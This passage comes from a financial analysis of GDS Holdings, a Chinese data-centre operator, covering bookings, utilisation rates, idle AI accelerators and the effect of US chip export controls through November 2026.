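If the guess applies to bookings, customers ordered about 235 megawatts for ordinary servers in six months. In 2025, GDS expected about 105 megawatts of non-AI orders for the whole year. The categories do not match exactly because AI services also use ordinary servers, especially when models act as agents that run programs and search the web. But better chip supply cannot be the direct cause of all the growth. Huang said that customers' traditional cloud business was also expanding significantly.

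The same guess can be used to estimate how many chips GDS's customers will need. If move-ins in 2027 are just double those of 2026 and half the capacity is for accelerators, they will use 235 megawatts. At the CloudMatrix system's 1.46 kilowatts per chip, that is about 160,000 chips, more than a quarter of the 910Cs that Huawei planned to make in 2026. Newer chips will use different amounts of power, and other suppliers will provide some of the chips. Even so, this is a large number for one data-centre company's tenants, who will be competing for chips with the carriers and the cloud companies' own data centres.

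### If the chips arrive late

In August, Yang Liu of Morgan Stanley asked management whether the take-or-pay contracts would protect GDS's revenue if customers got their GPUs late. Huang replied that domestic chips were catching up and that traditional cloud demand was also growing, and Liu asked again about the contracts.

Newman did not give a direct yes or no. He said each contract had a fixed delivery date but the move-in period varied, and GDS tried to choose customers who would commit to a short one. He said customers could move in faster or slower than GDS had forecast, but he did not expect a material difference.

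His answer suggests that the contracts protect GDS better against a long delay than a short one. The customer must eventually pay in full, but until then its bill normally rises only as it installs servers. GDS estimates that a 100-megawatt order would earn RMB220 million of adjusted EBITDA a year once full. If the customer moved in steadily over four quarters, GDS would earn about RMB110 million in the first year. If the chips did not arrive until the last day of that year and the contract set no earlier minimum, it would earn almost nothing. GDS would keep the order, but the earnings would come several months late, after it had paid for much of the building.

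### New sites far from the big cities

For years GDS had stayed near the largest cities and left remote AI projects to others. In the first half of 2026, about half its bookings came from new markets, including Ulanqab and Horinger in Inner Mongolia and Shaoguan in northern Guangdong province. It was also talking with customers about a campus in Zhongwei, in the Ningxia region.

GDS said customers wanted sites for single clusters of a gigawatt or more, and it had increased its land bank to nearly 4 gigawatts by May. Huang expected the new markets to handle both training and inference. Cheap electricity matters more when chips are inefficient. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Inner Mongolia was among the places cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. GDS has not said whether its tenants receive this discount.

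The new land is less ready for use than GDS's older sites near the cities, most of which already had energy quotas. In the new markets GDS usually buys the land first and receives a power quota once it has a customer. Huang said quota applications had to pass the municipal and provincial authorities and then the central government. Almost all of the roughly 3 gigawatts that GDS still had available in August was in new markets.

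The three-year plan that GDS presented in May called for 500 to 800 megawatts of bookings a year. At about RMB20 million per megawatt, the three years would cost RMB30 billion to RMB48 billion, which GDS rounded to RMB30 billion to RMB50 billion. It expected to borrow about 60% of the cost. By August its bookings target for 2026 was above 800 megawatts, and it had raised its planned spending for the year to RMB10 billion.

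The rush of orders gave GDS little power to raise prices. Huang described prices for new business as stable, and Newman expected revenue per square metre to be about 3% lower in the fourth quarter than a year earlier, partly because more of the space was in cheaper places and partly because older contracts were still being adjusted to current prices. GDS expected a yield of 10 to 11% on its new investment, about the same as on its existing data centres.

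### The results of 25 November

GDS was building faster than ever when it reported its third-quarter results. The newsletter article *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company had 191,930 square metres under construction, 2.6 times as much as a year earlier, and that customers had committed to 91.3% of it. Yet GDS cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from RMB10 billion to about RMB8.5 billion.

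The forecast counts cash paid during the year. Newman said the year's work would cost about RMB12 billion, of which GDS would pay its suppliers about RMB3.5 billion later. The lower forecast was therefore not a sign that GDS was slowing construction to wait for chips. The broker Daiwa also attributed the cut to payment timing, according to 格隆汇's *大行评级｜大和：下调万国数据目标价至20港元，重申“买入”评级* (2026).

GDS also made a net loss attributable to ordinary shareholders of RMB5.5 million, compared with a profit of RMB712 million a year earlier, according to 格隆汇's *万国数据-SW(09698.HK)第三季度归母净亏损为550万元 同比由盈转亏* (2026). Revenue rose 10.1%. The earlier profit came in the quarter when GDS sold data centres to its listed property fund, and such sales brought it gains of RMB2.36 billion in all of 2025. Profit probably fell mostly because GDS had no similar gain this time.

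METROHK's *萬國數據季度轉盈為虧，蝕550萬* (2026) reports that gross profit fell 2%, and Sean says that power costs reduced the margin.

Management attributed the spending cut to payments to suppliers, not chip supply, and neither the missing gain nor the higher power costs point to a chip shortage. GDS did not change its 2026 forecasts for revenue and adjusted EBITDA. As in August, it expected customers to take about 12 months to move in, so it had not extended that period to allow for late chips. But the 2026 forecasts depend mostly on older orders. Daiwa expects a year-end backlog of about 1.15 gigawatts for delivery in 2027 and 2028, and customers will need far more domestic chips to fill that space.

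## Whether Chinese data-centre utilisation suffered

GDS's data centres are fuller than they were before the first chip rule. Customers occupied 70.5% of its area in service in September 2022 and 81.2% in September 2026. Between those dates, journalists in China and abroad reported that most of the chips in many new Chinese AI data centres were idle. The reports and GDS's figures can both be correct, because floor space filled with idle servers still counts as occupied.

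The controls could have left floor space empty where customers could not get accelerators. They could also have left chips idle in occupied space, where customers rushed to buy accelerators before a ban or had to accept ones that did not suit their software.

### GDS's floor space since 2022

| Date | Utilisation rate |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | about 67% |
| September 2022 | 70.5% |
| Early 2023 | about 72% |
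| June 2024 | 72.4% |
| September 2024 | 73.6% |
| December 2024 | 73.8% |
| March 2025 | 75.7% |
| June 2025 | 77.5% |
| September 2025 | 74.4% |
| December 2025 | 75.5% |
| March 2026 | 77.3% |
| June 2026 | 79.2% |
| September 2026 | 81.2% |

The figures from September 2024 onwards leave out the international business. With it, the rate that month was 74.4%.

The utilisation rate was hardly higher at the end of 2024 than in early 2023, and the second chip rule came during that period. But the cloud companies were still absorbing space they had ordered before the controls, so the flat rate is weak evidence about the controls' effect.

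A better test is the gap between the commitment rate and the utilisation rate, which a chip shortage should widen. The gap narrowed from 25.1 percentage points in September 2022 to 18.5 in September 2024, 14.0 in June 2025 and 13.2 in June 2026. GDS also reported that move-ins in 2025, when AI orders paused, were the highest for five years.

### The fall of September 2025

The gap did widen in the third quarter of 2025, to 17.9 points, when the utilisation rate fell by three points although customers occupied more space than before:

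- June 2025: 479,186 ÷ 618,060 = 77.5%
- September 2025: 486,607 ÷ 653,762 = 74.4%

GDS published enough detail to separate the causes:

| Step | Area utilised (m²) | Area in service (m²) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | 479,186 | 618,060 | 77.5% |
| Add move-ins, subtract departures | 501,223 | 618,060 | 81.1% |
| Add newly finished buildings | 501,223 | 668,942 | 74.9% |
| Subtract buildings sold to the property trust | 486,607 | 653,762 | 74.4% |

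New buildings account for the whole fall. They added 50,882 square metres, including all the halls for the 152-megawatt order. The 81.1% figure is somewhat too high if any customers moved into the new halls during the quarter.

The sale to the listed property trust lowered utilisation by another half a percentage point because the space sold was 96% full. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (SSE 2025) reported that the data centre, in Kunshan near Shanghai, had been fully contracted for three years and that GDS had billed for more than 92% of it, so the building stayed nearly full through most of the period of controls. But GDS had good reason to sell a full building, so this one is not typical.

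The utilisation rate then rose by almost five points between September 2025 and June 2026, as GDS's area in service grew by only about 31,000 square metres while customers moved into a net 56,000. GDS had received few new orders in the middle of 2025, and its area under construction had fallen from 132,235 square metres to 72,764 in a single quarter. If chip supply caused the pause in orders, as GDS said, the shortage helped to raise the utilisation rate a year later.

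Newman expects the rate to fall back into the 70s, according to Sean. The current scale of construction makes that almost unavoidable. If GDS started with 81.2% of June's area in service utilised, and customers moved into a net 21,307 square metres in a quarter, as they did in the second quarter, finishing about 37,000 square metres of new space in that quarter would take the rate below 80%. GDS had more than five times that area under construction. It is also preparing to sell more data centres to the property trust, probably in early 2027, which would lower the rate a little further if those buildings are full.

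A utilisation rate of 70–79% would therefore be poor evidence of a chip shortage. Customers taking much longer than the expected 12 months to fill their halls would be better evidence.

### VNET and the national market

In September 2026, GDS's rival VNET had 1,127 megawatts in service in its wholesale business, where one customer takes a whole hall or building. Customers used 797 megawatts (Sean), or 70.7%, about ten points below GDS's utilisation rate.

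The comparison is rough because VNET's figure measures power and GDS's measures floor space. Both companies also faced the same chip rules, so the controls could explain the difference only if VNET's customers had more trouble getting chips than GDS's did. How quickly each company opened new halls is at least as likely a cause.

In late 2024, the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost put the average use of server racks across China's industry at under 60%, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*. GDS's rate was then about 74%. That rate is based on square metres rather than racks, but the gap is large enough to show that GDS was doing better than the average operator. Its sites were close to the largest cities, while much of the empty capacity was farther away.

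### Idle accelerators

In March 2025, Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused, the best-known figure on idle computing. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) makes clear that she was citing Chinese news outlets, though she had also spoken to contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells accelerator servers. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* repeated the figure alongside a count of more than 500 AI data-centre projects launched in 2023 and 2024, of which over 150 were operating. The 80% figure is an upper limit and covers only new capacity, so it cannot describe Chinese data centres as a whole.

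TMTPost's estimate of compute utilisation is more clearly defined. In the first half of 2024, AI computing centres in China supplied 1.7 billion card-hours (one accelerator available for one hour), and customers used 560 million of them, which TMTPost reported as 32%.

The first half of 2024 had 4,368 hours, so 1.7 billion card-hours correspond to about 390,000 accelerators available around the clock. The Chinese magazine Caijing estimated that China added about a million accelerators in 2024 alone, roughly 700,000 H20s and 300,000 Huawei chips (ChinaTalk). The 32% figure therefore probably excludes a large part of the country's chips, perhaps including many that big cloud companies use themselves.

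Some idleness is also normal. According to the same Chinese reporting, a reasonable utilisation rate is 40 to 60% for public clouds and 25 to 40% for government clouds, while privately held computing resources generally stay below 5%. A rate of 32% is therefore low for a commercial cloud but normal for a government one. It is still far below what one would expect if every accelerator in the country were scarce.

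Most accounts attribute low utilisation to the way the centres were built. Local governments and companies with no experience of AI bought chips assuming they would be profitable to own, and often put them in places without customers. ASPI Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* also points to competition between local governments, and Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cites Chinese reports that operators lacked the skills for complex AI work. Some owners claimed to have clusters of 10,000 accelerators, but these were spread over several sites and could not train one model together.

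Demand also shifted from training to inference. Dozens of companies had started training their own large models in 2023, but by late 2024 only about 10% of the 188 models approved in China were still in active training, according to TMTPost, which gave no source for the count. Inference was growing fast but did not yet use all the capacity freed by the decline in training, and many of the remote centres were too far from users to suit it.

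This could all have happened without export controls, but the controls probably made it worse in two ways. First, Caijing reported that they set off panic buying in 2023, and a planner at a large technology company said the company had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices that year. Chips that buyers hoard for fear of a ban are more likely to end up with owners who cannot use them. Second, the controls were part of the reason buyers turned to domestic chips. Caijing found the worst idleness at centres run by state-owned telecoms carriers and local governments, and attributed this partly to their use of domestic chips, which it called usable but not yet good to use.

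Rental prices followed the same course. By September 2024, renting Nvidia accelerators in the cloud cost less in China than in the United States (ChinaTalk). Such low prices would be unlikely in a general shortage, though some of the cheap offers may have been for poor services. Shortage and surplus could exist together because a developer that needed thousands of well-connected chips in one building could not use spare capacity spread over several provinces.

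Technical experts interviewed by Caijing expected the surplus to last until about mid-2025. In July 2025 JPMorgan still saw a "mild oversupply" of training capacity in some remote regions but considered GDS's exposure to it "very limited", according to the summary of its note in AllMind AI's *This data center stock will be a winner*. By the first half of 2026 about half of GDS's new bookings were for remote markets. Large customers would have had little reason to book there if the empty centres nearby had met their needs. Some of the old centres may well still be idle, since a few hundred badly connected chips in another town are of little use to a company planning a single gigawatt cluster.

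### What the brokers expected from more chips

Brokers covering GDS in 2025 mostly treated chip supply as the limit on its growth. Bank of America said in July that new H20 shipments could speed up move-ins, bring more orders and raise utilisation at GDS and VNET (GuruFocus' *NVIDIA (NVDA) Anticipates Resumed GPU Shipments to China, Boosting Key Sectors*). In August the bank attributed the delay in AI orders to chip shortages. Morgan Stanley expected H20 approval to ease the cloud companies' equipment bottleneck and made GDS its preferred stock in the industry (GMT8 Press' *U.S. stock market anomaly* (2025)).

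JPMorgan went further and upgraded GDS from neutral to overweight. *JPMorgan upgrades GDS Holdings stock rating to Overweight on AI demand* (2025) reports that the bank raised its forecast of 2026 adjusted EBITDA by 7%, cited strong demand for inference, and named Alibaba as the customer behind the order of about 150 megawatts. The bank also raised its price target from $34 to $46, and GDS's shares rose 7.77% to $37.72 that day (Finviz's *GDS Holdings (GDS) Surges 7.77% on JPMorgan's Bullish Rating*).

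JPMorgan's forecast was never properly tested because the expected H20s did not arrive. GDS's bookings roughly halved in the third quarter, which fits the view that chip shortages were delaying orders, though a single quarter is weak evidence. Bank of America's point about move-ins has less support, since customers were already moving in at the fastest rate in five years without new H20s.

In September 2025 Bank of America turned its attention to domestic chips, which it said were progressing well and supporting data-centre orders. It raised its Hong Kong price target for GDS from HK$49.7 to HK$52.8, but its forecasts of adjusted EBITDA for 2026 and 2027 by only 1 to 3% (Stock News' *Bank of America Raises GDS-SW (09698) Target Price to HK$52.8* (2025)). Goldman Sachs upgraded the sector in December, partly because the cloud companies were planning to use several kinds of chip. GDS's shares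 gained more than 5% in early trading after the news that Washington would allow H200 sales (Stock News' *Hong Kong Stocks Movement* (2025)). By February 2026 JPMorgan expected GDS's AI projects to accelerate because of more domestic chips, greater clarity about the H200 and more AI applications in use (Deep News' *GDS-SW Shares Climb Nearly 3% in Afternoon Trading*).

Bookings in 2026 fit the forecasts based on domestic chips better than those based on Nvidia's. Demand also grew for reasons unrelated to chip supply. Alibaba said in 2025 that the number of tokens its services processed was doubling every two to three months, and Huang guessed that only about half of GDS's new business was for accelerators.

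Another argument is that domestic chips raise demand for data centres because they need more power and space for the same computing. The hardware comparisons support this, and the extra floor space would also raise the utilisation rate. But GDS's figures do not isolate the effect, because customers who simply wanted more computing would place the same orders. GDS's prices also did not rise in 2026, which suggests that data-centre operators could meet the extra demand, whatever its source.

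### The share price in November 2026

GDS's shares fell nearly 60% in 2026 up to the third-quarter results (METROHK), during a year of record bookings and rising utilisation. On the morning of the results they fell another 9.64% in New York, to $12.46, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GDS Holdings (GDS) Stock Price, News & Analysis*. The same page showed the Nasdaq 100 down 4.11%, so a weak market may account for part of the drop. METROHK's report highlighted the net loss and the lower gross profit.

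GDS's revenue for the quarter was 1% below market expectations and its adjusted EBITDA was 2% above them. Daiwa liked the company's new schedule for delivering its backlog but thought the main rise in revenue might not come until the second half of 2028. It cut its forecasts of adjusted EBITDA for 2027 and 2028 by 10 to 16% and its price target from HK$50 to HK$20, but still recommended the shares (格隆汇).

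The lower forecasts explain only part of the lower target. At HK$50 a share, GDS's equity would be worth roughly RMB84 billion, and the company had net debt of about RMB31 billion in June. If the whole business lost 16% of its value and the debt stayed the same, the shares would lose about 22%, which would put the target at about HK$39. Daiwa must also have put a lower value on each yuan of earnings, or on other assets such as the stake in DayOne.

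Late chips could cause the revenue delay Daiwa expects, but so could the building schedule alone. GDS will deliver the backlog over two years, and customers then need about a year to fill each hall. The fall in GDS's share price is therefore weak evidence of a new chip shortage.

### A China without the controls

Nobody can observe how full these data centres would have been without the controls, and the utilisation rate would be a misleading way to judge it. Suppose that free access to Nvidia's chips had brought GDS another 40,000 square metres of orders, and that those halls had also opened just before the end of September 2025. With customers yet to move in, the rate would have been:

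486,607 ÷ (653,762 + 40,000) = 70.1%

GDS would have had a larger business but a utilisation rate four points lower, so the area that customers occupy is a better measure, provided it is adjusted for buildings GDS has sold. By June 2026 that area was 13.2% larger than a year earlier, or 16.2% with the space sold to the property trust added back. Measuring the effect of the export controls would require an estimate of how much faster the area would have grown without them.

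Free access to Nvidia's chips would have worked against GDS in some ways. The chips need less power and space for the same work, so customers would have used more floor space only if they had bought enough extra computing to make up the difference. At the idle AI centres, free access would have reduced panic buying and the number of unfamiliar chips, but speculators could have bought even more hardware.

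A convincing estimate would need records for individual contracts showing when the customer signed, which chips it planned to use, when the hall was ready and when the servers arrived. A researcher could then compare halls for accelerators with halls for ordinary servers at the same operators, before and after the H20 restriction of April 2025. If the restriction mattered, orders and move-ins should have slowed much more in the accelerator halls.

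Even that comparison would have to allow for DeepSeek, which raised demand for inference a few months before the restriction, and for the Chinese government's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia's chips. Beijing might have favoured domestic chips even without American controls, though probably later and less firmly. Comparing the same customers' orders in Malaysia would remove some of these problems but add others, since most of the capacity they leased there was for ordinary processors serving users outside China.
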